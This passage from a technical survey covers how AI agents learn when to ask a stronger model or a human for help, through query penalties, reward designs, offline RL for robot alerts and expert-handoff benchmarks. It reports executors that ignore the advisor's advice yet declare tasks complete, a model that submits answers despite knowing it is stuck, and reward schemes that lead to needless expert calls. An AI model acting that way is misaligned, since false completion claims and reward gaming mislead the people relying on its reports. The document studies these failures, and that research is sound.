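| 0.10 | 0.029 | 2.78 | $22.09 | 48.0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.103 | 2.03 | $18.78 | 34.0% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.147 | 1.55 | $16.63 | 29.3% | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The higher query penalty reduced the number of questions as intended, but the success rate fell sharply. An agent that never asks succeeds 18 percent of the time and incurs no penalty, so its return is 0.18 at every value of λ. Both new policies had lower returns than that under the penalties they were trained with. At λ = 0.35, the original policy would also have had a higher return than its replacement.

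The old data are one likely reason. In the invented task above, the return for staying silent at the first contact point includes penalties for two later questions. At λ = 0.50, these penalties lower the return from 1 to 0.705, even if the new policy would never ask those questions. With new training runs, ARIA would gradually stop asking them and the value of silence would rise. Noise in the table and the easier training tasks may also have made advice look better than it was. The results show that a designer can make ARIA ask less without retraining it, but they do not show that the resulting policy suits the new λ.

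### Advice that the executor ignored

Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model read the failed attempts and assign each one a main cause from a list of 14. On SWE-bench, failure to check the work properly was the main cause of 86 percent of the executor's failures when it worked alone, 68 percent with random asking and 34 percent with ARIA. That was 70 failures with random asking and 26 with ARIA.

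With ARIA, the most common cause of the remaining failures was the executor ignoring advice, which accounted for 58 percent of them, compared with 16 percent under random asking. ARIA asked most often before delivery, where the executor also ignored advice most often, 36 to 40 percent of the time. On τ²-bench, the rate stayed below 7 percent.

The judge was the same Gemini model that had given the advice, so Sowietzki and colleagues checked 40 of its labels by hand. They agreed with 35, but with only 7 of the 10 from ARIA's runs. They also confirmed that when the advisor's last review in these attempts found the work off track, the executor received the advice, changed nothing and declared the task complete.

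Better use of advice would not turn all of these roughly 45 failures into successes. Solving every one would raise ARIA's success rate to 78 percent, well above the 62 percent that the advisor achieves when it does the tasks itself, so some of the ignored advice must have been wrong or insufficient.

It might help to tell the executor to take the advice seriously and depart from it only on good evidence, as Anthropic suggests. Anthropic adds that "a passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong". Another remedy is to let the stronger model take over. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) train a policy that permanently hands it the rest of the task once signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, have built up. The executor can then no longer ignore advice, but the stronger model has to do all the remaining work at its higher price.

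### A separate policy for each setting

Sowietzki and colleagues tested one pair of models from the same family, on one system, and trained separate policies for each benchmark. The differences between those policies suggest that a table from one domain would not work well in another. For instance, all three SWE-bench policies ask before delivery when the output is clean and there has been no earlier advice, but none of the τ²-bench policies do.

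Anthropic found similar differences between executors. A reminder to consult the advisor raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet models and slightly lowered the success rate of Opus models. In tasks where the executor would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later to ask, a reminder on the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. A designer who replaces the executor may therefore need to retrain the asking policy.

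Training is cheap by the standards of language models. At ARIA's average test cost of 44 cents per task, 150 training tasks cost about $66, and running both models on 100 candidate tasks to choose the training set would add about $115. ARIA saves about 26 cents per task compared with the random mixture of models that solves equally many tasks, so the designer would recover the total cost after roughly 700 tasks.

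## Language-model agents trained by reward to ask for help

ARIA leaves its language models fixed, but a designer can instead train the model that needs help, so that asking becomes one of its actions. The model writes a question in an agreed format, a program sends it to the oracle, and the model continues with the reply added to its text. The same trained weights determine when the model asks, how it words the question and how it uses the answer.

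The usual training signal is a single score at the end of each attempt. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It makes every token more likely in above-average attempts and less likely in below-average ones. If all the attempts fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. If one succeeds after the model asks three questions, training reinforces all three, even if two were pointless.

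### Three rewards for a household robot

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares an end-of-task reward with more detailed ones. In its task, Ask-to-Act, a person asks a simulated robot to bring "the cup" in a home that has several. At each step the robot either uses one of 116 skills, such as going to the coffee table, or asks a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, location or size. A small multimodal model, trained by PPO for 50 million steps, controls the robot.

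The simplest reward paid 10 points for success and subtracted 0.01 per step. A second one paid for subgoals, such as picking up the right cup. The full reward was

10 for success + 2.5 per subgoal + up to 1 for useful questions − 0.05 per question over a limit − 0.01 per step

Llama 3, a larger language model, identified the useful questions in advance. It was given a description of the home and of the object the person wanted, and it listed the subgoals and every good sequence of questions. If a task needed three questions, each useful one immediately earned a third of a point.

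| Training | Success in new homes | Success with new kinds of ambiguity | Questions in new homes, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Subgoal reward | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 |
| Full reward, unable to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |

With the success reward, the robot never completed a task and never asked a question. It had to make several correct choices before receiving any reward, so it probably had no successes to learn from.

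With the subgoal reward, the robot learned to fetch objects but succeeded about as often as a robot that could not ask questions. A program that picked a random object of the right type and handled it perfectly did slightly better, at 37.3 percent. The robot asked nearly four times as many questions as it needed, so either the questions were uninformative or it ignored the answers. Under the subgoal reward, the robot gets no reward from asking until it has asked a good question, understood the reply and chosen the matching object, whereas the full reward rewards a good question immediately.

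Even the best robot asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions. Questions beyond that minimum normally incurred a penalty, but it was tiny compared with the 10 points for success. An extra question increased the expected reward if it raised the probability of success by little more than half a percentage point. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed one, two or four extra questions without a penalty, both the number of questions and the success rate rose.

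### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

Llama 3 could list the useful questions because it had the identity of the object the person wanted. Nobody has such a list in real software work, so *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) creates one by deliberately removing or obscuring information. It adds three to five blockers to each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Blockers are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details that an agent cannot guess. For example, one task is to count quick pit stops, with no definition of "quick".

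The agent discovers many blockers only as it works. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the database blockers when it could explore, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. A language model plays the human who answers the questions. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the missing detail or a fixed reply that the question is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

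precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of only 8 percent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent. If it resolved the same four blockers with five questions, it would score 80 percent. If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, an extra question raises the expected score when its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. An agent with a score of 60 percent should therefore ask only if that chance is above 30 percent.

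The next table gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all missing details supplied and then with only the option to ask for them.

| Model | Databases: details supplied | Databases: can ask | Ask-F1 | Software: details supplied | Software: can ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
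| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

On the full leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 32 percent of the software tasks and 27 percent of the database tasks. The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models in the table rarely asked for help, while Gemini asked many poorly aimed questions about databases. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

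Success rates fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 resolved each of four blockers with a probability of 0.61, it would resolve all four in 14 percent of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36 percent of the time, close to the measured 39 percent. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 only about 1 percent on databases, so the blockers it resolved were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

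### A reward for each question

Trinh and colleagues found Ask-F1 too sparse to train on directly. It gives one number for a whole task, so it does not identify which questions were good. It is also zero for every attempt that resolves no blocker, whether the agent asked nothing or asked ten irrelevant questions. They replaced it with

- +0.3 for a question about an unresolved blocker
- −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question
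- at the end, the share of blockers the agent found

Solving the task earns nothing. The reward depends entirely on the questions, which removes most of the delay.

In a task with four blockers, finding one earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end. A question is therefore worth asking if its chance of finding a new blocker exceeds

0.1 / (0.55 + 0.1) = 15 percent

When an agent's Ask-F1 is above about 31 percent, this threshold is lower than the one implied by Ask-F1, so the training reward favours more questions than Ask-F1 does.

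Early in training, the opposite risk is that the model may learn to stop asking. Asking nothing earns zero, while asking loses points if fewer than 15 percent of the model's questions find a blocker. Trinh and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the final reward only if the agent has found at least one blocker. But the condition changes nothing, because the share of blockers found is already zero when the agent has found none.

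Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 other tasks from each domain. Precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all improved. Training only on database tasks also led the model to ask better questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller than those within a domain.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect gaps it could not fill alone. The model could also have improved just by learning to ask several specific questions per task. That habit would transfer between the two domains because every task in both has at least three blockers and the same kind of simulated human. Tests on tasks with nothing missing would help distinguish the two explanations. With 30 test tasks, a success rate near 30 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, so small gains are hard to measure.

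### EAPO: expert help that fades

Rewarding individual questions requires some way to recognise good ones. *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rewarding only the final answer. Its 7-billion-parameter model practises competition mathematics and may consult up to three copies of a larger model, QwQ-32B, at the same time. This help makes correct answers more common during training, so the model has more successes to learn from.

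The program then withdraws the help. At training step s, it accepts each expert's answer with probability 1/s and otherwise treats it as unavailable. Every answer gets through at step 1, 10 percent at step 10 and 1 percent at step 100. The model also gets fewer turns per problem as training continues. (Song and colleagues mention a penalty for consulting experts, but their reward formula does not include one.)

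They tested the model without experts on three sets of competition problems, with 32 answers to each problem. The model averaged 42.5 percent before training. The table compares ways of withdrawing help. Its middle column is an estimate of how much help each provides over 315 steps, assuming the model asks equally often throughout.

| Probability of accepting an answer at step s | Total help, relative to 1/s | Score without experts |
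|---|---|---|
| No experts in training | 0 | 59.2% |
| 0.02 throughout | 1 | 59.7% |
| 1/√s | 5.4 | 62.8% |
| 1/s | 1 | 64.1% |
| 1/s² | 0.26 | 59.8% |

Song and colleagues chose the fixed rate of 0.02 to match the total help under 1/s, which by this estimate implies a run of about 315 steps. Half of the accepted answers under 1/s would then arrive in the first 13 steps. Concentrating help early in this way scored 4.4 points higher than spreading the same amount evenly. This is good evidence that the timing of help during training matters, but it does not test whether the model asked at the right moments within a problem.

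The gap between 1/s and 1/√s is only 1.3 points, and the table includes no measure of variation between training runs, so the best speed of withdrawal is uncertain. The expert also has to contribute something new. When the experts were copies of the model, the final score was 58.9 percent, no better than training without help.

The model trained with EAPO consulted experts less as training went on, and increasingly only for difficult problems. But almost no answers reached it late in training, so it would have lost little by not asking at all by then. EAPO uses questions to improve the task policy and doesn't produce a policy for asking that can be used later.

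### When the price is too high

An agent that can still query its oracle after training also has to control how much it spends on queries. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model, FlyBy-4B, that can send a short question to any of three stronger models at different prices. The stronger model receives the question but not the problem FlyBy-4B is trying to solve.

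FlyBy-4B first learned to ask from a small set of examples, including 95 in which a question had rescued a failing attempt. For each rescue, all four continuations without the answer had failed and at least three of four with it had succeeded. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

1 − λC for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

Here C is 0 for the attempt in a group of eight that used the fewest resources and 1 for the one that used the most, counting both the model's own computing and its questions. Failed attempts incur no penalty because the model could otherwise increase its reward by using fewer resources on attempts that fail.

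This also means that help can be worthwhile on hard problems even if it raises the success rate only slightly. At λ = 0.1, an attempt with the largest penalty is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A model that succeeds half the time needs to reach 56 percent, but one that succeeds 5 percent of the time needs only 5.6 percent. With a flat penalty of 0.1, both would need a gain of 10 percentage points.

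The original model solved 21.2 percent of 1,158 hard problems at least once in eight attempts. The examples raised this to 36.4 percent and reinforcement learning to 46.0 percent, the latter at 30 percent lower cost than the original model. Asking one question at the start of every problem gave only 34.1 percent.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues stopped the model just as it was about to ask for help. Letting it ask raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points, while letting it reason for up to 512 more tokens had essentially no effect. Asking was therefore the better choice at these moments, but the test did not compare them with random ones.

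Lee and colleagues also varied the price. At λ = 0.05, the model increasingly chose the more expensive oracles, while at 0.1 and 0.2 it mostly stayed with the cheapest. At 0.2, training began to discourage some correct attempts. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed, six of them at almost no cost and one at the highest cost. The expensive one earns 0.8, but the group's average is

(6 × 1 + 0.8 + 0) / 8 = 0.85

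Training therefore makes this attempt's questions less likely, even though they led to a correct answer. At λ = 0.1, the same attempt would earn 0.9 against an average of 0.8625, so training would still reinforce it. Lee and colleagues chose 0.1 as a compromise. They do not report that the larger penalty reduced accuracy, and in this example six other attempts succeeded without the penalized questions.

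A loss of accuracy does appear in Rajput and Vogelstein's *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), where a 7-billion-parameter coding model works from deliberately unclear instructions. The designer sets a budget for the average number of questions per task, and the program adjusts the price after each batch of attempts:

new price = old price + 0.1 × (average number of questions − budget)

The price cannot fall below zero. Most budgets in the table have two results because Rajput and Vogelstein ran the training twice.

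| Budget | Questions per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0 or 0.25 | close to the budget or below the untrained rate | below 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72, 0.78 | 74.8%, 76.1% |
| 1.0 | about 0.86 | 76.4%, 77.8% |

Training with the smallest budgets, 0 and 0.25, left the model worse than before. Every task had at least one defect in its instructions, so a model with a very small budget often had to guess. With a budget of 0.75, the trained model got better results than the untrained model and asked fewer questions. Raising the budget above 1.0 brought no further gain.

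Asking fewer questions does not explain the improvement at 0.75. Training also improved the questions and the code, and models improved even when their budgets were too large to have any effect. When both the untrained and trained models asked exactly one question, the trained model still passed 7.1 percentage points more tests.

### Never asking and asking needlessly

Some training schemes instead penalize agents for not asking for help. *SWE-Protégé* (Kon et al., 2026) trains a small model to consult a stronger one on software tasks. *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) points out that this training heavily penalizes any attempt that never calls the expert. An agent that can fix a bug by itself then earns more reward by making one unnecessary call, provided the reward deducted for the call is smaller than the penalty.

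The rewards differ in how much a question must help before it pays, and so in the mistakes they encourage.

| Reward | When a question pays | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Act, success only | If it leads to success many steps later | Never asking |
| Ask-to-Act, full reward | If it is on the list, or raises success by over half a point | Asking too often |
| HiL-Bench | If it has a 15 percent chance of finding a blocker | Silence in beginners, extra questions from skilled agents |
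| EAPO | If it improves the final answer at all | Asking freely while answers still get through |
| FlyBy, λ = 0.1 | If an attempt at full cost multiplies the chance of success by 1.11 | Avoiding costly help on problems it often solves |
| SWE-Protégé | If the agent has not yet called the expert | One needless call on easy tasks |

Other researchers try to prevent both failures at once. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that can consult a textbook and earns a bonus for doing so. The bonus shrinks during training but never disappears, because the model has less reason to look things up as it gets better at solving problems. A judge also labels each look-up useful, neutral or harmful, so a redundant one earns less credit even if the final answer is correct.

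*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a second model with fixed weights, rather than a judge, to score questions. This model estimates the probability of the correct final answer before and after each reply, and the question's score is the logarithm of the later estimate divided by the earlier one. The score is log 2 if the reply doubles the probability, 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged, and negative if the reply is misleading. The method needs only the correct answer to each training problem, which the end-of-task reward already requires.

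Kim and colleagues reward asking for help based on how hard the problem is for the model. Their 7-billion-parameter model first tries each training problem 16 times alone. If it succeeds 12 times or fewer, it earns a point for calling a stronger model. Otherwise, it earns a point for not calling. Even before the model has learned to write good questions, this reward teaches it whether to call.

In the last stage of training, the reward also depends on the final answer. Kim and colleagues warn that rewarding only the final answer could make the model call too often, so they reward the tokens before the call mainly for the right decision about whether to call, and the tokens after it only for a correct answer.

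The trained model called for help on about 20 percent of the problems in MATH500, a relatively easy set, and on 85 percent of those in the much harder AIME competition. Before training, it had tended to call less often on harder problems. But the reward for calling depends only on whether the small model fails, so it also encourages calls on problems that the stronger model cannot solve.

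## Learning to ask without a live oracle: robot logs and unseen experts

A language model can practise asking for help over thousands of attempts because another program answers its questions. A human operator would not tolerate that many badly timed questions, and some agents have no access to their oracle until training has ended. In either case, the agent has to learn from records of past help or train with a stand-in for the oracle.

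Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used recordings of 134 simulated missions to train a robot to decide when to alert its remote operator. The robot explores rough, partly unknown ground by itself while the operator supervises. If it gets stuck or keeps driving over ground it has already covered, the operator can place a waypoint, a spot on the map for it to drive to. The researchers then put the trained policy on a real robot without further training.

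### Two actions and their rewards

At each step, the robot either continues alone or alerts the operator. It can't observe how skilled the operator is or whether help would work where it is. Its policy therefore uses a window of recent history, including speed, movement, explored area and the time since the last alert, along with maps of nearby obstacles.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a step | +1 |
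| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot alerts, the operator helps, and the area grows by Δ | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) |
| The robot alerts, the operator helps, and there is no progress | −1 |
| The robot alerts, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot alerts, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |

The last row stops the robot from learning that alerts are bad merely because an operator was busy. But it also means a stuck robot earns more by alerting an absent operator at every step than by waiting quietly, so the reward doesn't discourage repeated alerts.

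Successful help earns between 6 and 11 points. A gain of 1 square metre earns 8.3 points and a gain of 5 square metres earns 10.9, and larger gains add little more. The robot therefore learns mainly whether help will work, and much less about how much it will achieve.

These rewards also do not subtract what the robot would have achieved alone. A robot that is certain to make progress by itself, earning 1 point, would still get more immediate reward from alerting an operator who always answers, even if progress follows only about a third of the answers. With such an operator, a robot trained on this reward alone would ask far too often.

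### Why learning from logs needs caution

Learning from a fixed set of records is called offline reinforcement learning. Ordinary Q-learning does badly at it because each update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, even if the records don't contain that action. Suppose the logs contain no alerts on open ground. Continuing alone there is worth 10 and an alert is worth 6, but the neural network, generalising from tunnels, estimates the alert at 14. The update uses the 14, which inflates the values of earlier states too. Trying an alert would correct the estimate, but a robot that learns only from logs can't try one.

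*A Maintenance Planning Framework using Online and Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this overestimation to the mismatch between the policy being learned and the one that collected the data, made worse by sampling and approximation errors. The remedy that Jiang and colleagues chose is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It aims for estimates that are too low rather than too high, by adding a penalty to the training objective. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) gives the penalty in a simple form:

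penalty = average Q-value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution − average Q-value of the actions in the data

Training reduces the penalty, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data and raises the values of those in it.

With only two actions, it is easy to work out what this does to an asking policy. Let f be the share of visits to a state in which the logs contain an alert, and draw the comparison actions evenly from the two options. The penalty becomes

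(0.5 − f) × (Q(ask) − Q(act))

If the fraction f of logged visits that contain alerts is less than half, the penalty pushes the value of asking below the value of acting alone. For an agent that keeps its values in a table, minimising the squared error plus this penalty lowers Q(ask) by (0.5 − f) / 2f and raises Q(act) by (0.5 − f) / 2(1 − f). The next table uses a penalty weight of 1, as Jiang and colleagues do.

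| Share of visits with an alert | Q(ask) falls by | Q(act) rises by | Total shift against asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.24 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 0.25 | 24.7 |

A successful alert earns at most 11 points, so a shift of 24.7 would rule out almost any alert in a state where the logs hardly ever contain one. The figures for the robot will differ, because a neural network spreads the effect over similar states and some versions of the method use a different comparison. But the shift is in the same direction, and it may help explain why the robot ended up using few alerts even though its reward strongly favors them. A policy learned this way also reproduces some of the patterns in its logs. If operators in the records rarely received alerts in some kind of trouble, the robot will be slow to ask there, even when help would be valuable.

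The robot also has the usual problem of delay, since a waypoint may take many steps to pay off. Jiang and colleagues use n-step updates, which add up the next n recorded rewards before turning to an estimate:

target for Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × max Q(sₙ, a′)

A multi-step update moves a reward back n steps at once instead of one step. The recorded rewards depend on what the robot and the operator did next in the log, so the target partly reflects the old behaviour. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses this tendency to keep the estimates closer to the value of the policy that collected the data, which reduces the excessive pessimism of earlier conservative methods. Its multi-step update consistently did better than single-step methods on a standard set of offline benchmarks.

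### Predicting its own progress and the operator's help

The robot's network has two more outputs, each a number between 0 and 1. One predicts how well the robot will progress on its own, and the other predicts how much progress will follow if the operator steps in. Jiang and colleagues took the training targets for both from the logs. For the first, they left out the periods when the robot was following an operator's waypoint.

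The robot alerts the operator when Q(ask) is the higher Q-value, without using these two predictions directly. But all three outputs share most of the network, so training the predictions makes it recognize signs of trouble and of useful help that it might take much longer to learn from the reward alone.

The helpfulness label has the same flaw as the reward, since it includes progress the robot would have made without help. Jiang and colleagues picked 40 simulated situations at random and replayed each one with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95 percent interval 6.5 to 9.0). The simulated operators therefore helped on average, but this does not show that the network can predict where they will help.

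### Simulated missions

For training and testing, the researchers needed operators who would answer immediately and vary in skill. They built two operator models from a study of 27 people, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026). The 134 missions also came from this study. One model places waypoints as a novice would and the other as an expert would.

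The learned policy had three competitors:

- A threshold rule alerts the operator if the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or has explored nothing new in 10 seconds.
- A score rule uses the two side predictions without Q-values, and alerts if predicted progress alone is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2.
- LinUCB is a contextual bandit, a learner that estimates the immediate reward of each action in the current situation and ignores what comes afterwards.

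Each policy ran 50 missions with novice operators and 50 with experts, on maps the robot had not trained on. The table also includes the learned policy without its side predictions. The alert counts are estimates, calculated by dividing the average area by the average area per alert.

| Policy | Area, expert help (m²) | Alerts | Area, novice help (m²) | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 199.0 | 24 | 189.7 | 40 |
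| Score rule | 218.6 | 15 | 205.4 | 19 |
| LinUCB bandit | 224.3 | 13 | 205.8 | 16 |
| Learned policy, no side predictions | 220.2 | 13 | 198.6 | 13 |
| Learned policy, full version | 232.0 | 11 | 217.0 | 13 |

The full version explored the most with either kind of operator, and its lead over every competitor is too large to plausibly be chance. It also recovered fastest after alerts, taking 29 seconds with expert help, compared with 39 for the bandit and 71 for the threshold rule.

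Jiang and colleagues' policy beat the score rule and the bandit, and they infer that planning ahead helps in itself. The fourth row casts doubt on this, because without the side predictions the policy that planned ahead explored no more than the bandit. With expert help, the difference of 4 square metres could be chance, and with novice help the bandit explored 7 square metres more, about two and a half standard errors. Planning ahead did help somewhat with novices, since the robot recovered in 46 seconds instead of 57 and used slightly fewer alerts.

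The bandit did this well despite two handicaps. It adds up its inputs with fixed weights, while the other policy uses a neural network that can follow trends over time. It also adds a bonus to actions it is uncertain about, but its estimates were frozen here, so the bonus could only make it repeat mistakes.

Looking ahead probably adds little because the 6 to 11 points an alert earns immediately already reflect the progress that follows the operator's help. A bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, could not learn much if the robot earned a reward only at the end of a mission.

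The side predictions account for more of the gain. With novice operators, adding only the prediction of the robot's own progress raised its area from 198.6 to 215.9 square metres, nearly the full version's 217.0. Adding only the helpfulness prediction raised it to 203.8. With experts, the two predictions were about equally useful, and the full version did better than either alone. A bandit with the same network and side predictions would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from looking ahead, but the researchers did not test one.

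### Twenty people and a real robot

The researchers then recruited 20 people, mostly novices, to supervise Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, as it explored outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts, one with the threshold rule and one with the learned policy. They could place waypoints in all three. During every session they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch the robot all the time.

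| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | none | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14 percent more with the learned policy than with threshold alerts and 19 percent more than with no alerts, and both differences were statistically significant. Operators also reported the lowest workload with the learned policy. The differences in recovery time and trust were not significant, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may find the threshold rule easier to trust because its alerts match what they can see, such as a robot that has stopped.

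Alerts may help partly by reminding a busy person to look at the robot. One participant was glad of the help "while I was verifying objects". But the threshold rule gave more alerts than the learned policy and increased the area explored by only 27 square metres over having no alerts, compared with 109 for the learned policy. The number of alerts therefore can't explain the learned policy's advantage over the threshold rule.

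It also doesn't seem to come from more successful alerts. Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session for the threshold rule (17 × 0.47) and about seven for the learned policy (10.7 × 0.63). Unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four. Successful alerts may have helped more when the learned policy chose their timing, or the operators may have done better with fewer interruptions. The study measured whole missions, so its results can't separate these two explanations.

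This is unusually good evidence for learned asking, because the oracle was a real person and the policy had not encountered that person, the site or the physical robot before. However, the comparison was less demanding, because the 20 participants never used the bandit. In simulation, the bandit was 8 square metres behind the learned policy with expert help, while the threshold rule was the weakest competitor, at 33 behind. Neither test included a baseline that sent alerts at random moments, as often as the learned policy did.

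### An expert the agent has never met

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting with no logs either. The agent, called the novice, masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces unfamiliar tasks with an expert available, and at each step the asking policy chooses which of the two is in control. The expert and the new tasks are both absent from training, and even during the test the asking policy can observe the novice's internal workings but not the expert's.

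They call the general problem Yield and Request Control (YRC), and their collection of test tasks YRC-Bench. The later journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls the case without an expert in training YRC-0. Here the asking policy stays fixed once the test begins. The problem is easier when an agent can keep learning from a mentor after deployment, and there are proved guarantees for that case.

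### One score for a range of prices

The reward at each step is the task's own reward minus a charge when the expert is in control:

r = R(s, a) − α × R̄ × (1 if the expert acts, otherwise 0)

R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the new tasks, and α is a price between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about zero, because the charges use up what the expert earns. (The published formula leaves out the last factor, but this property requires it.)

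The right penalty for using the expert depends on the user, so Danesh and colleagues test each policy at six values of α, from 1/6 to 1. They plot its average return against α and use the area under the curve as its score. The table compares four invented policies, assuming that the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, and that the novice alone earns 4.

| Policy | Return before charges | Return at α = 1/2 | Return at α = 1 | Area |
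|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice always acts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Expert always acts | 10 | 5 | 0 | 3.47 |
| Coin toss at each step | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.40 |
| Expert acts on the 10 steps that matter | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.36 |

The first three score almost the same, although the expert is active on none, all and half of the steps, respectively. The score rises substantially only when the expert is active at the right times.

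If the same policy runs at every value of α, its return falls linearly as α rises, so the area under the line is the return at the midpoint times the width of the α range. The midpoint between 1/6 and 1 is 7/12, so the area ranks policies exactly as their returns at α = 7/12 would, apart from sampling noise. It cannot show whether an agent would ask for help more often when α is lower.

The score also doesn't count how often control switches between the agent and the expert. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation for a software package on the same problem, adds a second penalty, applied at every switch. Over 100 steps, a policy that tosses a coin at each step switches about 50 times, while one that uses the expert for a single continuous stretch in the middle switches twice. That difference would matter a lot if the expert were a person with other work to do.

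### Rehearsing with a weaker copy

Even a simple asking policy has a setting to choose, such as how low the novice's confidence must fall before the expert takes over. Tuning this setting on the training tasks would not help, because the novice has mastered them and never needs the expert. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test with stand-ins.

| Role | In the test | In rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
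| Agent that needs help | The novice | A weakened copy of the novice |
| Expert | The expert | The novice |
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |

For most environments, they made the weakened copy by giving it half as much training. For robot-arm tasks, they gave it 10 demonstrations instead of 100. To set a confidence threshold, they ran the copy for 64 episodes, recorded its confidence at each step, and took every tenth percentile, starting from the 0th, as a candidate. They then let the copy and the novice share control under each candidate and kept the threshold that produced the highest reward.

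The rehearsal is useful only if the copy struggles with the training tasks about as much as the novice will struggle with the new ones. Danesh and colleagues wanted the copy's score on the training tasks to match the novice's score on the new ones, but they accepted looser limits because matching the scores in so many environments would have taken too much computation. The copy had to score at most half of what the novice scores on the training tasks, and at most five times what the novice scores on the new ones. A copy near the second limit needs much less help than the novice will, which could lead to a threshold at which the novice asks the expert too rarely. A copy with less training may also be less confident in general, so with a threshold that suits the copy, the novice may hardly ever ask for help.

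To check the second limit, the designer has to know how well the novice does on the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict the test results without some idea of how much harder the new tasks are. They also dropped environments where they could not build a suitable copy, because they found that rehearsal worked poorly in many of them. The published results therefore come from environments that favour the method.

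### Results in nineteen environments

They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies. The 23 methods, counting variants, appear to consist of

- three fixed rules, under which the novice always acts, the expert always acts, or a coin toss decides
- random asking, with rehearsal choosing the probability
- five rules based on the novice's confidence in its next action
- seven versions of a detector for unfamiliar situations, each with different inputs
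- seven versions of a policy trained by PPO on the new tasks with the real expert.

The last group has access to everything the others lack, so it serves as an estimate of the best possible result. The next table compares it with the others in each environment. For the robot-arm tasks, the percentages show how far the *weakest* full-access version leads the best other method.

| Environment | Change from training to test | Best method without full access |
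|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (grid world) | 5×5 to 8×8 grid | Matches full access |
| LavaGap (grid world) | Size 5 to size 7 | Close to full access |
| DistShift (grid world) | First layout to second | Clearly behind |
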